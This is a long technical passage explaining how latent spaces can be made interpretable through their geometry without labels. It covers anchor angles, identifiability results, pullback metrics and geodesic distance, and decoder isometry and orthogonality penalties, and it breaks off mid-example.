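# Latent Spaces Designed to Be Interpretable by Their Geometry, Without Labels

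## What angles and distances in a latent space can explain

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually corrects the parameters until the output is good enough. The network turns each input into an intermediate list of numbers before producing an output. This list is a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point, and the space that holds these vectors is the network's latent space.

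Nobody ordinarily chooses what the coordinates of a latent space mean. In the approach described here, engineers try to supply meaning through geometry. They constrain a network's architecture or training so that the angles and distances between latent vectors track the states the vectors represent, even though nobody has labelled those states. A state is a condition such as an object's position or the role of a cell in a puzzle. A label is an annotation of the state one wants to read, provided by a person or some other outside source.

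### A small model

Suppose a fixed camera takes 32-by-32-pixel pictures, each showing one white disc on a dark background. Each picture consists of 1,024 numbers, but if the disc never changes size, the pictures differ only in the disc's horizontal and vertical position. A network called an autoencoder can use this to compress the pictures. Its encoder maps each picture to a latent vector of, say, two numbers, and its decoder maps that vector back to 1,024 pixel values. The narrow point between the encoder and decoder is called the bottleneck.

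Training minimizes a measure of error called the loss, which for an autoencoder is usually the squared difference between the picture and its reconstruction. This loss does not include the disc's position. But the decoder can only get the position from the bottleneck, so if it learns to redraw the disc in the right place, the latent vector must carry the position in some form. The loss does not determine that form, so the two numbers might be "across" and "up", mixtures of both, or a badly stretched and bent map of the same square.

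A regulariser is a term that engineers add to the loss to favour a property they want. Its weight sets how much that property counts relative to accuracy. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders on colours. They scaled every latent vector to length one and added a regulariser that penalises pairs of vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which spreads the colours out.

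Constraints of this kind build the interpretation in during training. Post-hoc methods look for meaning in the latent space of a finished model, so they can be used on models that somebody else has trained. Faremi, Visentin and Longo (2026), in *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding*, describe a built-in explanation as the model's own output and a post-hoc explanation as an outside approximation with no guarantee of faithfulness. This somewhat overstates the advantage of built-in methods, because a regulariser can favour a geometry without achieving it, and a tidy geometry can track something other than what its designer intended.

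### Angle and distance

The inner product of two vectors a and b is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . The length of a is the square root of a·a, and the Euclidean distance between a and b is the length of a − b. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

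The vectors (3,4) and (6,8) have lengths 5 and 10 and an inner product of 18 + 32 = 50, so their cosine is 50/50 = 1 and the angle between them is zero. Their difference is (3,4), so they lie 5 apart. Whether they represent the same state depends on what length means in the space. If direction recorded the disc's position and length recorded its brightness, the angle would be enough to compare positions. But if length recorded position, comparing only the angle would miss the difference between them. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) describes every choice of metric as a hypothesis about which differences are meaningful.

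The two measures agree once every vector has length one, because then

squared distance = 1 + 1 − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos(angle).

Unit vectors 30 degrees apart are a distance of about 0.52 apart. At 60 degrees the distance is 1, and at 180 degrees it is 2. A larger angle always means a larger distance, so both measures rank all pairs in the same order.

None of this makes an angle meaningful. Suppose the disc encoder sends two pictures to (1,0) and (1,1), which are 45 degrees apart. If we multiply the second coordinate by ten at the encoder's output and divide it by ten at the decoder's input, every reconstruction and the loss stay the same, but the vectors become (1,0) and (1,10), about 84 degrees apart. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that linear recommendation models allow exactly this kind of rescaling under one common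 regulariser. In a special case, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Bouhsine replies that the problem is the training objective, and that scaling vectors to length one during training, rather than afterwards, removes this freedom. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training on the cosine. Scaling during training solves the problem of stretched axes, but what the remaining angles represent is still an open question.

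### What "30 degrees from this anchor" would have to mean

An anchor is a reference vector for measuring other vectors. The anchor angle is the angle between a latent vector and its anchor. An anchor can be the encoding of a chosen example, a direction the designer fixed before training, or the network's own encoding of the input.

In the disc model, suppose the anchor is the encoding of a picture with the disc at the left edge, and a new picture lands 30 degrees away. That angle explains something about the new picture only if other pictures with the disc in the same place also land near 30 degrees, whatever else varies in them, and pictures with the disc elsewhere land at other angles. Interpreting the angle also requires knowing how angles correspond to positions. If the right edge is at 90 degrees and the angle grows evenly as the disc moves right, 30 degrees means the disc is a third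 of the way across.

In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each maze cell's representation and its input in a maze-solving network. Walls settled at about 90 degrees, cells on the solution path at about 102 and empty cells at about 113. Path and empty cells differ by just 11 degrees or so, which means the angle distinguishes them reliably only if it varies little within each class.

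A single angle also doesn't fully specify a direction. In three dimensions, the unit vectors 30 degrees from an anchor form a circle, and the disc's height could vary around that circle without changing the angle. Measuring angles from several anchors narrows down the possible directions.

### Stable, corresponding, used

Calling a latent space interpretable may mean that its structure is stable across training runs, that this structure corresponds to real states, or that the network uses it. People often confuse these claims, though each requires different evidence.

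To test stability, researchers retrain the model with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and compare the angles between the same inputs. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits, with a bottleneck of two numbers. The coordinates changed from run to run, but the distances between encoded images stayed roughly the same, as if the space had been rotated or mirrored. Their method assumes that retraining preserves angles, which they support with experiments but do not prove. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 models per experiment and report that all of them reached the intended geometry. Zela and colleagues used a single seed for each run, so nobody yet knows whether retraining would reproduce the angles of 90, 102 and 113 degrees.

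Stability across runs is weak evidence of correspondence. If every picture of the disc also contained its shadow, a network might encode the shadow in every run. Testing correspondence requires ground truth, preferably from cases not used to set up the reading. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports such a test on MolmoBot, a robot-control network that runs in a simulator where the true positions are known. The researchers moved the gripper and the target object around, fitted linear readouts of their positions from the network's activations, and tested the readouts in simulated houses excluded from the fit. Three dimensions were enough for each position. The readouts accounted for 92% of the variance in the gripper's position and 75% in the target's, and straight paths in the room stayed nearly straight in the latent space.

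Distance to the target is a single number in the world, but MolmoBot's activations represented it along two nearly perpendicular directions (cosine 0.04), one for the last 15 centimetres and one for anything farther. Anyone who assumed that a single anchor angle would track distance could easily have misread it. The paper therefore distinguishes between whether a quantity is readable and what shape its values trace, and a geometric interpretation needs both a readable quantity and the right shape.

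Both probes and shapes in a latent space can produce false positives. A probe is a small classifier trained with labels to predict a property from activations. In the experiments of *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), a probe for a concept that was absent from the latent space still scored above chance whenever a correlated concept was present. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a misleading shape in a language model's activations for text generated from eight hidden states, where each switch leads to a neighbour on a ring. Averaging the activations for each state gave a circle, but short-term memory alone could have produced it, since just after a switch the activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour. A minor ring remained after closer analysis, explaining 38% of the variance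 between the state averages at one layer.

Testing whether a model uses the information in a latent vector requires intervention, which means changing the vector and watching the output. Reading the information from the vector is not enough because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, activations can hold leftover information that no later computation accesses. In the disc model, one would turn a latent vector from 30 to 60 degrees, decode it, and see whether the disc moves another third of the way across. Fraser and Wielopolski did something similar when they removed the component of each latent vector along their anchor for red. The reconstruction error for red rose by 0.28, while the errors for lime, cyan, purple and the greys were unchanged to two decimal places.

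A clean geometry can also be wrongly credited with improving a model. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June. They pulled its internal number representations towards ideal circles, without training on its answers, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they copied only the sharpened circles back into the original model, accuracy reached 37.3%, but copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The circles may well matter to the computation, but sharpening them was not enough to produce the improvement.

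Philosophical work on representation sets similar conditions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that misrepresentation be possible. It does not require stability across retraining. That seems reasonable for explaining one particular model, but a design method would be of little use if it gave a different geometry each time.

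### How much "without labels" leaves out

The phrase covers several arrangements, and papers are not always clear about which one they mean.

- With no outside information, training uses the raw inputs alone, as with the digit autoencoders of Moschella and colleagues. The designers still choose the loss and the number of latent coordinates, and those choices are assumptions about the data.
- With pairs or augmentations, someone supplies the fact that two inputs show the same state without saying which state it is. Faremi and colleagues group maps of electrical activity on the scalp, and physiological convention treats a map and its sign-reversed copy as one brain state. They wrote this into the training data and the loss. Without it, when they allowed many clusters, the model spent separate clusters on the two signs.
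- With task supervision only, the model trains on correct answers to its task. Zela and colleagues trained on solved puzzles and used the cell classes to read the result. The line is thin here, because a solved maze already marks which cells lie on the path.
- With a few concept labels, people annotate a small share of examples. Fraser and Wielopolski labelled about 83 of 96,064 training samples as red, or 0.09%. This is cheap, but it is not label-free.
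- With labels for testing only, the annotations stay out of training and out of the construction of the reading. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters, trained on the choices alone, and only then compared the cosines with the clusters. This arrangement can accompany any form of training that leaves the state labels out.

Todd and colleagues show how misleading the vocabulary of supervision can be. Their model had no supervision on its outputs, but the loss used each number's known value to set its target point on a circle. On a circle that repeats every five numbers, for example, 3 and 8 share a target. The loss therefore depended on labels for the states in question.

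### Finding a structure and naming it

Unlabelled data can reveal structure because the inputs depend on the underlying states. Moving the disc by one pixel barely changes the picture, so a network that compresses the pictures is likely to place the two versions close together. Linking many such neighbours gives the layout of the whole square. Mathematical results only partly establish how much of the layout the data can determine, and under what assumptions.

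Mirroring every picture in the disc collection moves each disc on the left to the right, but leaves the pixel differences between any two pictures unchanged. A latent geometry built from those differences alone would be the same for both collections, so it could not be used to determine which side should be named "left" and which "right".

Circles have the same defect. Todd and colleagues note that theirs are determined only up to rotation and reflection, and they aligned them using the original model's average activations for known values. If training without labels produced twelve evenly spaced points on a ring, representing the months in order, there would be 24 ways to label the points that keep neighbouring months adjacent. Identifying January would leave two, one for each direction around the ring. Identifying February as well would leave one, but identifying July instead would still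 leave two, because July is directly opposite January.

Naming the parts of a well-structured latent space can take little work, but the names have to come from outside the geometry. Sometimes looking at the decoder's output is enough. Faremi and colleagues decoded the centres of four clusters into pictures of the scalp and found front-to-back gradients and left-right asymmetries consistent with known classes of brain state. The clustering had produced four unnamed groups, and the researchers could recognise the patterns because earlier work had described them.

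## Deciding which geometric claims unlabelled data can support

If two models fit the same unlabelled pictures perfectly but give different latent-space distances between two of the pictures, more pictures of the same kind cannot show which distance is right, because both models already predict them equally well. The distance in either model then depends on how training happened to turn out. Anyone who designs a latent space around angles and distances needs to know which of them the data can determine. Statisticians call this the question of identifiability.

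Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, treat a model as a family of probability distributions, one for each setting θ of its parameters. The model is identifiable if two different settings never produce the same distribution of observations:

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂.

They illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough flips will reveal it. But suppose a computer simulates each flip by drawing a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads whenever the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 and σ = 2 give the same probability as μ = 10 and σ = 20. A million flips would give a precise estimate of the ratio but could not determine μ or σ.

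More data or a better training algorithm would not remove the ambiguity, because it comes from the model itself. The ratio is still worth knowing, and for latent spaces the task is to find its counterpart, a quantity that is the same in every model that fits the data equally well.

### Different latent spaces behind the same data

Many generative models, including the variational autoencoder (VAE), assume that latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with independent coordinates of mean zero and variance one. In two dimensions its density is

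p(z) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

The density in this formula depends only on the length of z, so rotating every latent vector by 45 degrees leaves the densities unchanged. If the decoder first reverses the rotation and then works as before, its outputs stay the same too. The new model generates the same data with the same probabilities, but the vector (1,0) has become (0.71, 0.71), so a factor that affected only the first coordinate now affects both.

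A rotation doesn't affect a geometric reading, because it preserves the distances between points and the angles between vectors. But a flexible decoder can compensate for much more than rotations. Suppose we rotate each latent vector by 90 degrees per unit of its length. This swirl preserves vector lengths and areas, so the Gaussian density is again unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes the swirl gives the same outputs as before. Yet the vectors (1,0) and (2,0), which pointed the same way and were 1 apart, become (0,1) and (−2,0), which are at right angles and about 2.24 apart.

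Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover statistically independent sources from observations that mix them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they constructed families of them. They published a fuller version in 1999. One construction takes any two observed variables and builds a function of both that is independent of the first. If independence were the only criterion, the first variable, a raw measurement, would then pass for one of the hidden sources. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, the annotated list on his website, that the 1999 result concerns data without temporal structure, and that the same paper proposes an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity.

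Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that when the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, rotating the sources changes the distribution of the data, so only their order, sign and scale remain undetermined. Assuming non-Gaussian sources does not rule out rotations when the decoder is nonlinear and unrestricted, because the decoder can reshape a Gaussian variable into almost any other.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues used that reshaping to prove a related result about disentanglement, the aim of giving each factor its own latent coordinate. For any latent distribution with a density and at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the distribution unchanged while making each new coordinate depend on all the old ones.

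The white disc from the previous section illustrates the proof. Suppose the disc's position is spread evenly over a square, with coordinates from 0 to 1. Replace each coordinate by the standard Gaussian value with the same probability below it, rotate by 45 degrees, and convert back. A disc at (0.84, 0.5) goes to (1, 0), then to (0.71, 0.71), and finally to (0.76, 0.76). The centre of the square stays where it was. So if the disc moves sideways from the centre, both new coordinates change, although the new positions cover the square as evenly as the old ones.

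The same map also distorts distances. The distance from the centre to (0.84, 0.5) grows from 0.34 to 0.37, while the distance from the centre to (0.84, 0.84) shrinks from 0.48 to 0.42. Because one grows and the other shrinks, rescaling cannot make the two versions match. We also cannot tell which version is correct from pictures alone, however many we have.

Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data and models, but that real data may have structure that a method with suitable assumptions could exploit. To test existing assumptions, they trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 seeds and seven data sets. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without ground truth. Designers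 can avoid the theorem's limit by restricting the decoder, but then the meaning of the coordinates depends on whether the restriction suits the data.

### A length that survives a change of coordinates

One can also look for properties that the ambiguity doesn't affect, instead of trying to identify the coordinates. For example, suppose a decoder maps a single latent number z between 1 and 2 to the point (cos z, sin z). Its outputs trace an arc of a circle of radius one. A second model, with latent number w = z² and a decoder that maps w to (cos √w, sin √w), traces the same arc.

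| Point on the arc | z | w = z² | Length along the arc from the first point |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| third | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In the first model the points are evenly spaced, with gaps of 0.5. In the second the gaps are 1.25 and 1.75, so the middle point seems closer to the first point than to the third. We cannot tell from the data alone which spacing is true, but measuring along the arc gives two gaps of 0.5 in either model.

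To compute this length in the latent space, we need to know how far the output moves for each small latent step. In the first model, a step in z moves the output by the same amount. In the second, a step in w moves the output by 1/(2√w) times the step, so a step of 0.01 moves it by about 0.005 near w = 1 and about 0.0025 near w = 4. Adding up these movements gives √2.25 − √1 = 0.5 from w = 1 to w = 2.25, and √4 − √2.25 = 0.5 from w = 2.25 to w = 4. The two lengths are equal because the decoder's uneven response exactly cancels the uneven spacing of w.

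The same bookkeeping works in more dimensions. The Jacobian J(z) is the matrix of derivatives that says how each output changes with each latent coordinate. For the disc decoder it has 1,024 rows, one per pixel, and two columns. A small latent step v changes the output by approximately J(z)v, and the squared size of that change is

vᵀ J(z)ᵀ J(z) v = vᵀ G(z) v, where G(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z).

The matrix G(z) is the pullback metric. It measures a small step in the latent space by the size of the change that step produces in the data space, and it generally varies with z. The length of a latent path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them.

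G also determines angles, with uᵀGv replacing the ordinary inner product. The tenfold stretch in the previous section moved (1,1) to (1,10), so its ordinary angle with (1,0) was no longer 45 degrees. Suppose the original decoder preserved lengths, so that G was the identity matrix. After the stretch, G has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The inner product of the stretched vectors is then 1 and their lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is 1/√2 and the angle is again 45 degrees.

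### Why equivalent models agree

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, turned this observation into a theorem. They had in mind scientists who train a model on data such as the gene activity of cells, then read a map of cell types off its latent space. Two training runs on such data produced similar clusters but very different distances between them. They therefore looked for a distance that is identifiable, that is, the same in every equivalent model, and also meaningful. Identifiability isn't enough because a rule that sets the distance between any two different points to 1 is identifiable but tells us almost nothing.

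Their theorem concerns smooth decoders that satisfy four assumptions:

- **A1.** The latent space is compact, which here means closed and bounded. They regard this as a technicality, since computers only represent a finite range of numbers anyway.
- **A2.** The decoder is injective: two different latent vectors never give the same output.
- **A3.** The Jacobian has full column rank, so a small latent step in any direction changes the output.
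- **A4.** All the decoders under consideration have the same image, meaning that they cover the same surface in data space.

Syrota and colleagues say that normalizing flows, which transform data through invertible steps, and diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, satisfy these assumptions. Ordinary VAEs may violate A2. Researchers can check A3 on a trained model.

Under these assumptions, take two models a and b that generate the same distribution of data. For any latent vector in model a, decode it with a's decoder and find the vector in model b that decodes to the same output. In symbols this translation is

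A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)).

A4 ensures that a matching vector exists, and A2 ensures that there is only one. In the arc example, the translation is z ↦ z².

A small step in a's latent space and its translation in b's produce the same change in the data, because decoding the translated step with b gives f_b(f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))) = f_a(z). The pullback metric measures a step by the change it produces in the data, so it gives both steps the same length. The translation is therefore an isometry between the two latent spaces when each has its own pullback metric. This result, their Theorem 4.5, makes lengths, angles, areas, volumes and curvature identifiable.

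Theorem 4.7 applies the result to distance. Every path between two points in model a has a counterpart of equal length in model b, and vice versa, so the shortest paths in the two models have the same length. The geodesic distance between two pictures is therefore identifiable, even though their coordinates may differ completely between the models.

The angles in Theorem 4.5 are between two directions at the same point of the data surface, such as the starting directions of the shortest paths from one picture to two others. The anchor angles of the previous section are between whole latent vectors, measured at the origin. The theorem does not guarantee that the origins of models a and b correspond, and even adding the same vector to every latent vector can change these angles. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) are perpendicular, but adding (1,1) to both gives (2,1) and (1,2), which are about 37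 degrees apart. A designer who wants to use angles at the origin therefore needs a further constraint to fix the origin.

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance in the latent space is easier to compute than distance under the pullback metric, and Proposition 4.8 states when the two can agree. The pullback metric must be the same everywhere, which is possible only if the data surface has zero curvature. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube counts as flat in this sense because it can be unrolled without stretching. A sphere cannot be flattened this way, so every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances. When the surface is flat and the decoder preserves lengths, two equivalent models can differ only by shifts, rotations and reflections.

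The disc pictures come close to meeting this condition. Moving the disc one pixel to the right changes the picture by the same amount wherever the disc is, as long as it stays inside the frame, so a constant metric fits. But if the disc's brightness also varies, a one-pixel move changes the picture more when the disc is bright than when it is dim. With two directions of movement and one of brightness, the surface is curved, so no arrangement of the latent space can make all its straight-line distances agree with changes in the pictures.

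### Thirty trained models

The theorem applies to models that fit exactly the same distribution, which two real training runs never do. Syrota and colleagues therefore tested whether geodesic distances are more stable than Euclidean ones across training runs in practice. They trained 30 models with different seeds, drew 100 random pairs of test examples, and measured both distances between each pair in every model.

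They compared the two using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a pair's distance across the models divided by the mean distance. A pair that lies 4 units apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1, has a coefficient of 0.25. Dividing by the mean lets distances on different scales be compared.

They ran the test in two settings. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used three of the ten classes, a two-dimensional latent space and a decoder built to be injective, so that all four assumptions held. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, they used an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions. They did not guarantee that its decoder was injective, but they checked that the Jacobian had full rank.

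The computation begins with a straight latent line between the two points and adds an adjustable smooth curve that vanishes at both ends. The path is cut into short steps, the decoder maps each point to data, and an optimiser adjusts the curve to minimise the sum of the squared changes between successive outputs. Because a decoder can be unreliable in regions with little data, the method trains eight decoders per model and uses all of them when measuring a path. *Curveball Steering*, a 2026 paper on changing a model's behaviour by moving its activations along curved paths, averages the pullback metrics of several decoders for the same reason.

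In both settings, the geodesic distances had a lower average coefficient of variation, and the coefficients were less spread out. A t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated standard error, gave t = −8.64 for MNIST and t = −22.33 for CelebA. The printed p-value was 1.00 for both.

The p-value of 1.00 means the results agreed closely with the claim the researchers favoured, that geodesic distances vary less than Euclidean ones, because they stated that claim as the null hypothesis. Readers may mistake the value for a failure because researchers normally choose a null hypothesis they hope to reject, such as "geodesic distances vary at least as much as Euclidean ones", and so look for small p-values. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as unfavourable to it as the one observed. Here almost any other result would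 have been less favourable to the null hypothesis, so p was close to 1.

The values of t support the claim, but the p-value of 1.00 does not, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. Both values of t are negative, which means that geodesic distances varied less, and the difference was more than eight standard errors for the digits and more than 22 for the faces. If the hypotheses had been the usual way round, the same values of t would have given p-values very close to zero.

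The direction of the effect seems clear, though the t-values probably overstate the certainty. A standard t-test treats the 100 pairs as independent, but they all come from the same 30 models, so one unusual model affects many pairs. Using eight decoders per model may also have made the geodesic distances somewhat more stable. And if one run produced a larger latent space than another, all its Euclidean distances would count as changed, even if their proportions were the same. For the faces, the images along the geodesic and straight paths looked very similar, so the practical gain there was more in the measured distances than in the paths.

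Syrota and colleagues compare their result with that of Moschella and colleagues. They accept that ordinary latent distances are often stable enough to be useful, but argue that geodesic distances would add a guarantee and more robustness.

### The data metric, injectivity and the cost of computing

The pullback metric measures a step in latent space by the change it produces in the data, so someone must choose how to measure differences between data points. For the pictures of the disc, the obvious choice is the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Suppose the disc is six pixels wide and the room light can also vary. Moving the disc by one pixel switches roughly twelve pixels between black and white, a change of √12, or about 3.5. Brightening the whole background by a fifth of the black-to-white range alters nearly a thousand pixels, a change of about 6.3. The resulting geodesic distances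 would be identifiable and would agree across runs, but they would depend more on the room light than on the disc's position.

Syrota and colleagues raise this objection, asking whether they have replaced one difficult problem with another. They answer that most data come with units of measurement, which make choosing a metric much easier, and that an explicit choice makes an analysis more transparent. They also point out that they use the data metric only for infinitesimally small steps, which matters a good deal for the disc. Two pictures whose discs are 10 pixels apart differ as much, pixel for pixel, as two whose discs are 20 pixels apart, because the discs don't overlap in either case. But the distance along the surface is twice as long for the second pair.

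The reply about units is persuasive for lengths, temperatures or concentrations, but less so for photographs. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) argues that pixel distances match human perception poorly and are very sensitive to changes nobody can see. Comparing images by an ordinary classifier's internal features does not solve the problem, because tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can mislead the classifier and therefore distort the distances computed from its features.

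Other metrics are possible. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) notes that if a decoder outputs probability distributions, one can pull back the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures differences between distributions. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) measures small changes in the data by how far they move a pretrained encoder's latent vector, and blends this with the ordinary Euclidean metric. This avoids relying on pixels alone, but the result then depends on what the encoder learned to treat as similar.

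Injectivity is the assumption most likely to fail. If a decoder maps two latent vectors to the same picture, that picture no longer has a unique translation into the other model's latent space, and the proof fails. Syrota and colleagues answer that several current kinds of model are injective by construction and that a VAE can be given an injective decoder, as theirs was for the digits. The proof does not yet cover ordinary VAEs, but they take the CelebA result as a sign that the method can help when injectivity is not guaranteed, and they hope that a weaker condition will eventually be enough for a proof.

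Geodesic distances also take more computation than Euclidean ones, because each requires its own optimisation rather than one short calculation, and 1,000 pictures form 499,500 pairs. Syrota and colleagues reply that each optimisation has a limited number of parameters and is feasible, and that the extra computation is justified when scientific conclusions depend on the distances. Measuring only the distances to a few anchors would leave far fewer pairs.

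Two papers from 2026 aim to reduce the computation required. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) notes that repeatedly computing Jacobians takes significant computation, and substitutes a more tractable metric. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) trains a normalizing flow to approximately preserve distances within each small region of the data. Paths can then be computed in a simpler latent space and mapped back to the data with limited distortion.

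The method of Syrota and colleagues computes distances in a finished model with a suitable decoder, so it requires no change to training. The other option Proposition 4.8 leaves open is to design the geometry in advance, by constraining the model so that straight lines and simple angles can already be trusted. That constraint may not fit curved data.

### When the guarantee is only approximate

Exact flatness is a strict requirement, so it matters whether Euclidean distances remain useful under slight curvature. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) replace exact equivalence with a tolerance ε. They count two trained encoders as nearly equivalent if, after a rotation, reflection or shift, their latent vectors for the same input never differ by more than ε.

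They prove a bound on ε for models whose final outputs are identifiable, such as an autoencoder that reconstructs its data optimally. The bound depends on how much the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances. If it changes them by at most a factor of 1 + L in either direction, then

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. A decoder that preserves small distances exactly has L = 0, so ε is also zero and retraining can only move the latent space rigidly. The bound loosens quickly, though. With a distortion of 1% the square root is already about 0.14, and with 10% it is about 0.46. L is hard to measure directly, but Nelson and colleagues point to earlier findings that several common regularisers push networks towards preserving distances. In their own experiments with synthetic data, regularisation affected the stability of the latent vectors in the ways the theory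 predicted.

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion for a simpler class of models, in which hidden traits determine the probabilities of many yes-or-no answers. If the distribution of the traits is left free, exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters. But as the number of questions p grows, the remaining ambiguity shrinks at a rate of exp(−c(log p)²), faster than any fixed power of 1/p. They measure part of that ambiguity using the inner products between the vectors that describe the questions, which rotation does not change. Their decoder has a known, simple form, so the result does not carry over directly to neural networks, but it suggests that a failure of exact identifiability can be harmless when each hidden state affects many of the observed variables.

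All of these guarantees concern stability, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. They use "structural identifiability" for correspondence to the real states. To prove this correspondence, they also need to assume that the autoencoder reconstructs its data perfectly and that the process that turns states into data nearly preserves distances. For the disc, the second assumption means that equal movements should change the picture by about equal amounts.

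## Constraining the decoder so that coordinates have a meaning

The pullback metric G = JᵀJ describes how a trained decoder stretches its latent space. Designers can also choose a form for G in advance and add a regulariser that pushes the decoder towards it during training.

Each column of the decoder's Jacobian J is the rate at which the output changes as one latent coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared lengths of these columns, and the off-diagonal entries are the inner products between them. An isometric decoder has JᵀJ = I, the identity matrix, so a small latent step in any direction moves the output by the length of the step. For an orthogonal decoder, JᵀJ only has to be diagonal. Its coordinates still change the output in perpendicular directions, but the size of the change may differ between coordinates and across the latent space.

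An isometric decoder can fit pictures of a soft-edged disc that only moves, given a suitable unit of length. If the disc's brightness also varies, the data surface is curved and no isometric decoder fits, but an orthogonal one still does. Moving the disc to the right brightens the pixels at its right edge and darkens those at its left edge, while raising the brightness brightens both edges equally. The pixel-by-pixel products of these two changes sum to zero, so the corresponding columns of the decoder's Jacobian are perpendicular.

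### Penalties and their cost

A penalty for isometry can add up the squared entries of JᵀJ − I and average the result over the training pictures. A cheaper version draws a random latent direction v of length one for each picture and adds

(‖Jv‖ − 1)²,

where ‖Jv‖ is the length of the resulting change in the output. This is zero for every v only if JᵀJ = I. It requires a derivative in one direction, which takes about as much work as a few extra passes through the decoder. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, credit Atzmon, Gropp and Lipman with the idea of using local isometry as a regulariser for autoencoders.

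For orthogonality, the obvious penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ. But training can lower this sum without making any columns more perpendicular. If the encoder makes all latent vectors ten times longer, J shrinks tenfold and the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, used a penalty from Gresele and colleagues that ignores scale. For columns c₁ to c_d it can be written as

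ln‖c₁‖ + … + ln‖c_d‖ − ½ ln det(JᵀJ).

The last term subtracts the logarithm of the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the columns. For edges of given lengths, the volume is largest when they are perpendicular, and the penalty is zero only in that case. For two columns at an angle α, the penalty is −ln sin α, which is 0.14 at 60 degrees and 0.69 at 30 degrees.

This penalty needs every column of the decoder's Jacobian, which has about 12.6 million entries per picture for a decoder with 64 latent coordinates and 256-by-256 colour output. One could compare a random pair of columns at each training step instead, but 64 coordinates form 2,016 pairs, so the estimate would be noisy. Simon and colleagues computed full Jacobians for models with three, six and nine latent coordinates, and they regard enforcing the constraint efficiently in high dimensions as an open problem. With either penalty,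 if the data don't fit the constraint, increasing the penalty's weight brings the Jacobian closer to satisfying it but makes the reconstructed pictures worse.

### Polar coordinates

Suppose a decoder turns a distance r and an angle θ into a point in the plane:

(r, θ) ↦ (r cos θ, r sin θ).

The columns of the decoder's Jacobian are c₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and c₂ = (−r sin θ, r cos θ). Their inner product is zero and their squared lengths are 1 and r², so JᵀJ = diag(1, r²). The decoder is orthogonal but not isometric. A step of 0.1 in r always moves the point by 0.1, while a step of 0.1 in θ moves it by about 0.2 at r = 2 and 0.3 at r = 3.

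Now turn the latent axes by 45 degrees, so that each new coordinate mixes r and θ equally, and let the decoder undo the turn before it does anything else. It still produces the same points, but its columns are now (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2, and their inner product is (r² − 1)/2. At r = 2,

JᵀJ = [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5],

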